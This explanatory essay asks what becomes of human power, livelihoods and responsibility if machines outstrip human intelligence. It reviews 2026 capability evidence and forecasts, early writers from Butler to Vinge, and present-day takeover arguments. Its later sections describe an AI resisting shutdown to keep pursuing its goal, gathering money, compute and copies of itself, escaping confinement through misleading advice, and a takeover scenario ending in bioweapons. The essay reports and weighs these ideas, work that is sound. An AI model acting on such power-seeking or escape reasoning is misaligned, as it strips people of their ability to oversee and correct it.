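# What happens to people if machines surpass human intelligence, and who is responsible

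## What would it mean for machines to surpass human intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that require intelligence in people, such as playing chess, translating a letter or proving a theorem. For most of its history, the field produced specialized systems, such as programs that could only play chess. The leading systems today are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, program, do mathematics and work through long jobs on a computer as "agents", with little help. Developers, meaning the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, talk openly of building machines more intelligent than people. People have long asked whether they would still run their own societies or be paid to work if such machines existed, and who would be responsible for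 what the machines did. The answers depend a good deal on what "more intelligent" means.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Its defining feature is its generality. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compare older AI programs to animals. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can learn to do what the other does. A human who watches them can learn to do both.

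Building AI systems is intellectual work, so an AGI could presumably do it too. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good named the runaway form of this process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. People who expect AGI often expect superintelligence soon afterwards, in large part because of recursive self-improvement. A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The company says that no such system exists yet and that one is not inevitable.

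Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend or value. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, shows why this differs from ordinary engineering. Its programmers were not world champions. If they had typed in the move they thought best for every position, it would have played no better than they did and lost to Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat in 1997. Instead, they built a machine whose moves they could not predict but had good reason to think would lead towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the builders of a general system must likewise check what it is trying to do, because nobody can list every situation it will face and check its behaviour in each one beforehand. Nobody has rules that define acting well in the world at large the way the rules of chess define winning.

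### Three senses of "surpassed"

Machines surpassed people at single tasks long ago. Deep Blue could beat anyone at chess but could not play checkers. In a more recent example, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Anthropic reports, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. This is plainly superhuman performance, but only at one task, for which people chose the goal and scoring rule in advance.

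A claim that machines surpass people across nearly all intellectual work means little unless it specifies which people, what share of their tasks, and at what cost. A system might outperform the average tax lawyer but not a good one, or outperform the good one but cost fifty times her fee. The comparison also depends on the seniority of the job. A junior employee carries out a task that someone else has specified, a more experienced one finds a method for reaching a given goal, and a senior one decides which goals are worth pursuing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic found that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals.

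In one of its trials, teams of Claude agents worked on an open problem in alignment, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The trial measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own score and the score of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

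Machine intelligence can also be compared with that of society as a whole. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, once predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 and more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030. The gap between the two is larger than it may look. No individual knows how to make a jet engine starting from ore. People do most things by dividing the work among thousands and writing down what they learn, so a machine more intelligent than any individual could still be much weaker than humanity as a whole.

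Enough merely competent machines might also outdo a human society, since a developer can run thousands of copies of one model and they never sleep. In one of the futures that Anthropic sketches, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

### Power, economic position and responsibility

Power, in this debate, means people's ability to decide how their society runs and to reverse decisions they regret. Economic position means what they can earn and own, and the bargaining strength they have because they are needed. It is harder to picture people losing moral responsibility, which requires that when something goes wrong, there is a person who could have acted otherwise and is answerable to the victims.

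People could lose any one of these and keep the others. A retired teacher earns no wages but has the same vote as everyone else, and a whole population living on public payments or dividends from machine labour could, in principle, keep its vote too. Many people in prosperous autocracies today have good jobs but no say in who rules.

Responsibility can disappear even when people keep their property and jobs. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose learning algorithm approves fewer and fewer black mortgage applicants, although the bank withheld race from it. If the algorithm is complicated enough, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. People still own the bank and its staff still have their jobs, but a rejected applicant may find nobody who intended the result or foresaw it. Some officials might welcome this, since they are safer letting a machine decide if they would be blamed for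 wrongly overruling it. People could also remain responsible after losing everything else. If a company knowingly built a system that went on to seize a country, its directors would be to blame even if they had become powerless.

The three losses also require different levels of machine capability. A system that beats people at only one task can already act in ways its makers could not foresee, which makes it hard to assign blame. Wages come under threat when machines can do most of what employers pay for at lower cost, which is far beyond what a chess computer can do. To take control of a society against its will, machines would probably have to be more capable than the whole society, or at least the part of it that resisted. Far less capable machines could end up in control if people gave it to them or stopped exercising it themselves.

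### Where AI stood in December 2026

The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. Live Science reported this in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), along with a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI started using the method after hearing of his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. By early December, the LessWrong writer djbinder had counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined (*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

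Ordinary office work has turned out to be harder. In a report of November 17, Kelly Hong of the research institute Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from the institute's own work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Office work may be harder partly because nobody has an automatic way to check whether it was done well, whereas a computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of times until one passes.

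The share of AI research that AI itself does may matter more than either result because of recursive self-improvement. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic offered the estimate as one of several measures outsiders could use to follow what happens inside an AI developer. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" means led under human supervision.

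An outside check by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, followed on November 5. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if one includes other developers' models. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this from continuing over the next year.

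Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors. According to Globaia's summary, the gain comes mainly from AI helping human researchers, and AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

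### When forecasters expect it

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters have answered different questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports answers to an unusually exact question. Between April 20 and May 11, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and proven forecasters how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, in what year that will happen. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

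The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 50% chance by 2047. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, or who did very well on a similar public site. Their record is in geopolitics, so it is weaker evidence of skill at predicting when a technology will arrive a quarter of a century ahead.

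The 2050 date is conditional. Combined with the 80% figure, it implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, with even odds some years later. This is a rough calculation, since the institute took each median separately. On the other hand, the bar is very high, and a single occupation that was hard to automate would delay the date, as would a panel that was slow to agree. The experts also answered before the autumn's mathematics results, and AI had nearly reached one of their forecasts before the survey closed. The institute had asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

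AI developers' staff expect faster progress, though they were asked different questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's employees with American adults. It found that 91% of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that it covered 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults in August 2026. The summary also reports that employees thought AI could cover an average of 75% of their own working hours by 2030, compared with 28% for adults with jobs.

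Someone could agree with the employees and still accept the panel's date of 2050. A Nobel-level discovery is one great success in one field, and a model might make it while still being unable to do a hospital administrator's job. Much of the employees' work is also programming and AI research, where models are strong. Experience might explain why the employees and the public answered identical questions differently, since 59% of the employees say that a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of the adults who use AI at work. Self-selection might also explain it, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to join a company that depends on it.

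Leaders of AI companies have predicted earlier dates, using looser definitions. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought that AGI would probably arrive before the end of Donald Trump's presidency, as Gizmodo reported. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI systems to be able to design their own successors by the end of 2028, according to AInauten's *AI will help make a Nobel prize-winning discovery within a year*. The period Amodei gave ends in a year. Musk's date for AI more intelligent than any single human has passed. Whether he was right depends on the comparison, so a mathematician might well say he was, while Epoch's managers would say he wasn't.

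Individual forecasters also revise their forecasts in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, shifted to later dates for AGI during 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. Its model starts from a narrower milestone than AGI, the "Automated Coder", which is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

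## What did the first writers on thinking machines expect to happen to people?

People were arguing about what such machines would do to humanity long before anyone tried to predict when they would arrive. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman in his twenties who spent four years in the colony. Taylor and Dorin's *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes how he got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived and continued to grapple with it in many of his later books. Butler was thinking of steam engines and pocket watches, as there were no computers yet.

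### Butler's domesticated humans

In the letter, which Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints in full, Butler begins by contrasting the slow progress of animals and plants with the rapid advance of machines from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship in the world. Machines undergo something like natural selection, he argues, because people keep and improve the ones that serve them. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thinks this power will one day do for machines what intellect has done for humans. Meanwhile, more and more people spend their lives tending machines. He concludes that it is only a question of time before machines hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

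In Butler's letter, people become to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", without being conquered. Butler expects the machines to treat people well, because they will need people to build, feed and repair them, much as people need their cattle. His machines have no evil passions, and he thinks people will probably be better off under them, so Pessimists Archive misreads the letter when it introduces it as a forecast of hostile creatures. Butler then abruptly calls for a war to the death against every machine. If someone answers that such a war is impossible, he adds, this only proves that human servitude has already begun.

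That last remark is the most durable part of Butler's argument. Rapid improvement would make machines powerful, but Butler needs dependence to explain why people who saw this happening would not stop it. A mill owner who smashed his engines in 1863, for example, would have lost his trade to competitors.

Butler's comparison with evolution is weaker than his argument about dependence. People have bred dogs for usefulness for thousands of years and the dogs have not taken over, so one might expect selection for usefulness to produce better servants rather than masters. Butler could reply that each choice makes sense by itself and that nobody chooses their combined result, but that reply relies on his argument about dependence.

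In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler gave the argument to a scholar in an imaginary country. The scholar's treatise, "The Book of the Machines", so alarms his countrymen that they destroy almost every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Against people who think machines could never become conscious, the scholar argues that an observer would have said the same of the early Earth when it was a hot ball of rock. When others object that machines cannot breed without human help, he replies that red clover cannot breed without bees.

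Butler seems to have been pushing an analogy to see how far it would go, though his premises may still be true. Some of the letter is plainly comic. He remarks that people would love to see "a fertile union between two steam engines", and he offers the whole subject free of charge to the Philosophical Society. Many readers have taken both versions as satire on Darwin, but in a preface to the novel's second edition Butler wrote that he had no wish to laugh at Darwin and presented the chapters as an example of how people misuse analogy. After the letter, he had also argued the opposite case in "Lucubratio Ebria", which treats machines as extra limbs that extend people instead of ruling them (both pieces appear in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914).

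Butler clearly saw that machines threatened human power. He expected them to always need more attendants, the reverse of the modern fear that machines will take people's work. He insisted that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", but he blamed the whole "infatuated race" rather than anyone in particular.

### Turing's heresy

Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the basic principles of computing in the 1930s, was fond of *Erewhon* as a teenager. Turing (1951) mentioned it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, in which he asked listeners to suppose that intelligent machines were a real possibility and to look at the consequences.

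Alan Turing had in mind machines that would learn from experience, as a child does, and so would not be limited to what their makers had put into them. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that once such machines existed, it would not take them long "to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect them "to take control", as Samuel Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

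Turing gives reasons for expecting machines to become cleverer than people, but none for expecting this to put them in charge. Among people, the cleverest do not generally run the country. He borrows that step from Butler, whose machines gain power because people come to need them, and would gain it even if they were not especially clever.

Turing was more cautious in another BBC talk, on 15 May 1951. He said people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" but would still feel humbled as a species, as they would if pigs or rats overtook them. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

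Turing was more interested than Butler in who would lose their jobs. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of being put out of work, but thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He had been less reassuring in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He divided the people around a computer into masters, who plan its work, and servants, who feed it cards, and predicted that the computer would take over both roles. He warned that the masters might resist by wrapping their work in mystery and "well chosen gibberish".

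Scholars disagree about how much of this Turing believed. In 2004 Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the talk of machines taking control as "comic-strip stuff." In 2015 Diane Proudfoot read it as gentle mockery of people who panic about machines, though with a serious edge. On another reading, the talks satirize educated men in high positions, whom Turing wanted to see brought down to everyone else's level.

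Turing seems to have been fairly serious about his predictions, though he may also have enjoyed people's reactions to them. He made much the same points every year from 1947 to 1951, including in a technical report, a philosophy journal and on the radio. In the journal, he described what his machines would do as "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". He never discussed who would be responsible for the consequences. He did consider the complaint that building such machines was impious, but dismissed it as purely emotional.

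### Wiener on labour, speed and obedience

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In 1947 he refused to share his military research, and by 1949 he was warning of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty", in a piece quoted by Vice. In his 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he argued that an automatic machine is economically a slave, because its owner pays for its upkeep but owes it no wage. Workers who compete with slaves have to accept the terms on which slaves work, so the pay of workers who compete with machines would fall towards the cost of running the machines, and many would find no work at all. Wiener expected far worse unemployment than in the 1930s, in offices as well as factories.

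A lot depends on what counts as competing with a worker. A machine that does a whole job competes with the worker, but one that does the tedious half of it may make her more valuable. The collapse Wiener predicted did not come in the decades after he wrote, probably in part because so many machines helped workers instead of replacing them.

In the same book, Wiener discussed a machine imagined by Father Dubarle, a Dominican friar who had reviewed Wiener's earlier work. It would govern whole populations by calculating how they would react. Wiener thought such a machine helpless by itself, but he worried that a small group of people would use it to control everybody else.

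By 1960 Wiener was more worried about the machines themselves. In his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) defended Butler by name against the view that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put into it. His evidence was an IBM checkers program that revised its strategy by going over past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the man who had written it.

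Wiener then argues that people can stop a machine from doing harm only if they understand what it is doing while there is still time to act. Understanding may take them far longer than the machine takes to finish, so they may control it in theory but not in practice, even if it is no more intelligent than they are. He gives the example of a bottle factory told to produce as much as possible. Without any malfunction, it bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concludes that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they need to be certain beforehand that they have given it the aim they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

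He was also thinking of nuclear war. Nobody can train a machine on a series of real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games, and the machine might then win by the games' scoring even if the country did not survive.

This is recognisably the problem that researchers now call alignment, and it does not depend on superintelligence. Wiener's argument about obedience is weaker. He says people want a slave who is both intelligent enough to help them and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He argues that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a duller Roman must often have ended up directing his master.

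The Greek slave had interests of his own before anyone enslaved him, but a machine might have none beyond those its makers gave it. Wiener therefore also has to assume that an intelligent machine will come to pursue something other than what its owner wants. The bottle factory example suggests that this could happen without any ambition on the machine's part, if the owner states his wishes badly.

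Wiener also saw that machines could let people avoid responsibility, which Butler and Turing had not discussed. His 1960 article retells W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father uses a magic talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son, and that the company admits no responsibility but is sending £200 as consolation. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener described people who would like a machine to make a dangerous decision so that they will not have to answer for it. He thought scientists had a responsibility too. He wrote in 1960 that a scientist sees only a small part of what his work will lead to, but that this does not entitle him to assume that using new powers faster is always better.

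### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, the man who had lost to his own checkers program, thought Wiener was talking nonsense, and *Science* published his refutation four months after Wiener's article. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from rare malfunctions, puts out nothing that someone has not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

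If he is right, the machine's intentions belong to its maker, so the maker is responsible for what the machine does, and nobody can excuse themselves by saying that the computer decided.

But Samuel's argument does not answer Wiener's best example, the bottle factory, which ruins its owner even though it has no will and every instruction it follows came from a person. The problem lies in what Samuel calls "subsidiary" intentions, because a programmer can write every rule and still fail to foresee what follows from them. Samuel must have noticed this when his checkers program started beating him.

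His premise has also become harder to apply. Developers write the procedure by which a language model learns from text, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. People can still hold them responsible, but need a better reason than the claim that the model's intentions were the developers' own.

Samuel returned to the dispute in March 1981, when he commented on a much calmer paper of Wiener's from 1952. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of later developing an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. In a further draft, Samuel (1981) complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

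Samuel still conceded a good deal. In 1952 Wiener had taken comfort in computers being far bulkier and simpler than brains, but engineers were now promising chips with a million circuit elements. Computers had also gone further in handling information than Wiener had expected. The automatic factory was taking longer, because in the early 1950s hardly anyone had appreciated how much even menial factory work depends on eyesight. But it was coming, and Samuel thought Wiener's account of its effect on society still held. He added that computers would already be displacing many more office workers than factory hands if the growing economy did not need so much data processing.

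Twenty years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that Wiener was wrong, because he was worried about machines more capable than any that existed in 1981. The delay does count against his prediction about jobs, since he explained how machines would lower wages but badly misjudged how soon that would happen.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, added the step that makes the whole process feed on itself. Muehlhauser (2012) traces the idea to a lecture Good gave in 1959. The famous version comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and it runs as follows:

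1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

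Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that the main problem would come early, in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only slightly more than that. People could teach that machine how it was made and ask it for a better design.

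The move from step 3 to step 4 depends on unstated premises. Each improvement has to make the next one possible, and this might fail if better designs get harder to find faster than the designers get smarter. Chalmers makes this assumption explicit in *The Singularity*, a philosophical study of the argument, where he says that a gain in intelligence has to yield a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines.

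Good wrote in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not.

The condition in step 5 is odd because people are to learn how to control the machine by asking it. The machine must therefore already be under control, at least long enough to reply, and people must be able to tell honest advice from a trick. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat complains that people who quote the passage almost always drop the condition. For instance, the version on organism.earth, a website that collects Good's sayings, omits it.

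At the time Good was hopeful. He opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1962 he had predicted that the end of disease would cause overpopulation and that cheap robots would cause unemployment, but he expected the machines to suggest remedies for both. He wrote that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one first, he presumed the two machines would meet at a summit and decide to join up. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He did not discuss who would be to blame if the machine's suggestions turned out badly.

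Good seems to have later lost this hope. In 1998 he wrote a short third-person autobiography to accompany an award for computing pioneers. In it he suspected that "survival" in his old opening sentence should now be "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the autobiography out at the ceremony, but his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave Barrat a copy.

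The note's few lines contain no new argument about machines, but his opinion of people had changed. In 1962 he had hoped that two rival machines would merge. By 1998 he thought that rivalry between nations would keep anyone from holding back.

### Vinge and the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, reached the same conclusion five years before Good. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The "singularity" is the point at which existing ways of predicting the future stop working. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

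Vinge accepts Good's runaway process but rejects his condition. He says an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He then considers how people might stop or tame such a machine.

Vinge thinks a government ban on such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage. He also doubts that people could safely lock the machine up and use only its advice. A prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly than he did could surely, over some years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that also set him free. Wiener's bottle factory example makes the same point about speed. People could instead build rules into the machine's mind, but rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals,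 and competition would favour the rivals.

Vinge's arguments against bans and against built-in rules both assume that competitors cannot agree to hold back and then check on one another. He asserts this without examining any case in which governments have tried. His prison argument instead assumes that the jailers act on advice they cannot fully check.

Vinge expected people to lose their work first. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of jobs until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive work, and he counted this among the signs that the singularity was near. After that, human extinction was possible, and he thought it might not be the worst outcome, given how people treat animals. Butler had made the same comparison with animals but expected machines to treat people kindly. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose figures on computing power Vinge used, was content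 for machines to inherit the world.

If competition makes the singularity inevitable, as Vinge suggests, it is hard to say who would be to blame for it. But he also writes that people start the process and are free to choose its initial conditions, so presumably they are responsible for those conditions.

He recommended putting more effort into what he called intelligence amplification, which means using computers and networks to make people themselves more capable. He thought this was a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, and he suggested, among other things, letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. He was not confident that amplification would be enough. He compared the situation to setting off an avalanche, where it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

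## Why might more intelligent machines take power from people?

Alan Turing predicted that machines would take control, but he never explained why the cleverest should end up in charge. Writers this century have tried to fill that gap. They mostly have in mind a takeover, in which AI systems gain control of society against the will of the people in it. (Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step because institutions stop needing them, is a separate worry.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

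1. People dominate other animals because people are more intelligent.
2. Machines will become much more intelligent than people.
3. These machines will pursue goals.
4. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually do better with more resources, and worse if somebody switches it off.
5. The machines' goals may not be the ones people meant to give them.
6. So machines may take power from people, who may be unable to take it back.

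The usual illustration of the first premise comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Russell calls this the gorilla problem and asks whether people can expect to do any better once they build something more intelligent than themselves.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the fourth premise in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". A machine for curing malaria and a machine for winning at chess have different goals, but both would do better with more computing power, and neither could succeed if it were turned off. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it doesn't fear death and its only goal is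 to fetch the coffee.

In support of the fifth premise, Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith examines the whole argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a long study written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent will make it better at losing without changing its goal.

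### Intelligence and power

Carlsmith thinks the comparison with apes is suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on them. A person alone in the wild without education or tools would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many places. People will also have a good deal of say in how they build and train machines, which apes never had in how humans turned out.

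In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should worry about machines' power, meaning their ability to change their surroundings, rather than their intelligence. They point out that people today have much the same brains as their ancestors had before farming, but vastly more power, because they have inherited tools and knowledge. They argue that people can likewise limit how much power they give a machine, however intelligent it is.

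The usual reply is that machines can also draw on the knowledge people have accumulated. A language model has already learned from a large part of what people have written down, and copies of it might share information far better than any group of people could. Carlsmith lists ways such a system might gain power without physical strength. It could earn or steal money, rent computers to run more copies of itself, pay or persuade people to work for it, and take over factories that already run automatically. People can watch for all of these, and Carlsmith points out that building laboratories and factories is hard to hide. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a clever machine with no access to anything is not dangerous, but owners have a reason to give an agent more access, because that makes it more useful to them.

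In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Shahin Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, objects on physical grounds to predictions of human extinction. He complains that people who write about extinction spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on how the killing would happen. His main target is "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligence covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Kaveh replies that moving that much material around the world takes a long time, and that somebody would notice the preparations for a worldwide attack. He thinks the physical world is unlike chess, where you can be sure that a much stronger player will beat you even if you cannot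 say how.

This is a good objection to the date. It is a weaker objection to takeover in general, because a machine that could wait twenty years would not need to move the material itself. People would build the automated factories for their own profit.

The second premise, that machines will become much more intelligent than people, was the subject of a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write "AI 2027", challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport, and gave his arguments in writing. He called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". He first argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. Any intelligent system, he argued, is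 a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent". In that sense, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and nobody has a good reason to think that progress will stop just short of human intelligence. He added that abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists have found this in rats and primates, and the language models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either. He also reminded Pinker that in a 2022 discussion, Pinker had doubted that larger models would stop making mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two.

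Alexander has the stronger argument about progress, since models went from failing at sums to solving the Navier–Stokes problem in about four years. But Pinker's point about experiment still stands. A machine can do mathematics without a laboratory, but it can't work out by thought alone how a particular general will react to a strange order. To take over a country, it would need to know many things of this kind, and it could learn many of them only by trying something and risking discovery.

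### Power without a lust for it

Pinker raised another objection in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, mocking the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made a similar case in 2019. They argued that people want to dominate one another because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that machines have no such ancestors.

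Commenters in a forum thread, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, rightly replied that Pinker had missed instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same means, such as power. A robot built to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even with no lust for power, because it couldn't fetch the coffee once it was off.

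Still, an instrumental reason to seek power is much weaker than a drive for power, which can lead a person to seize it even when it does them no good. A machine for which power is only a means to some other goal has reason to seize it only if the power is worth the effort and the attempt is likely to work. A translation program, for example, gains nothing from owning a power station. This is presumably why Carlsmith limits his claim to systems that plan, understand how power works, and are intelligent enough to use it.

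The fourth premise also leaves open which goals developers will actually produce. Even if most possible goals would give a machine some reason to seek power, developers may be able to produce goals that don't, just as builders can make houses although most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses. If developers penalise every attempt to grab resources during training, they may get systems that rarely try. Carlsmith thinks this could help a great deal, but developers can penalise only the attempts they notice.

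As for the third premise, people could still hope in 2021 that useful AI would consist of many specialised tools, none of which pursued goals of its own. Carlsmith gave this possibility some weight. Developers have since invested heavily in agents because customers want to hand over whole jobs, and a system that does a whole job has to pursue a goal for hours or days.

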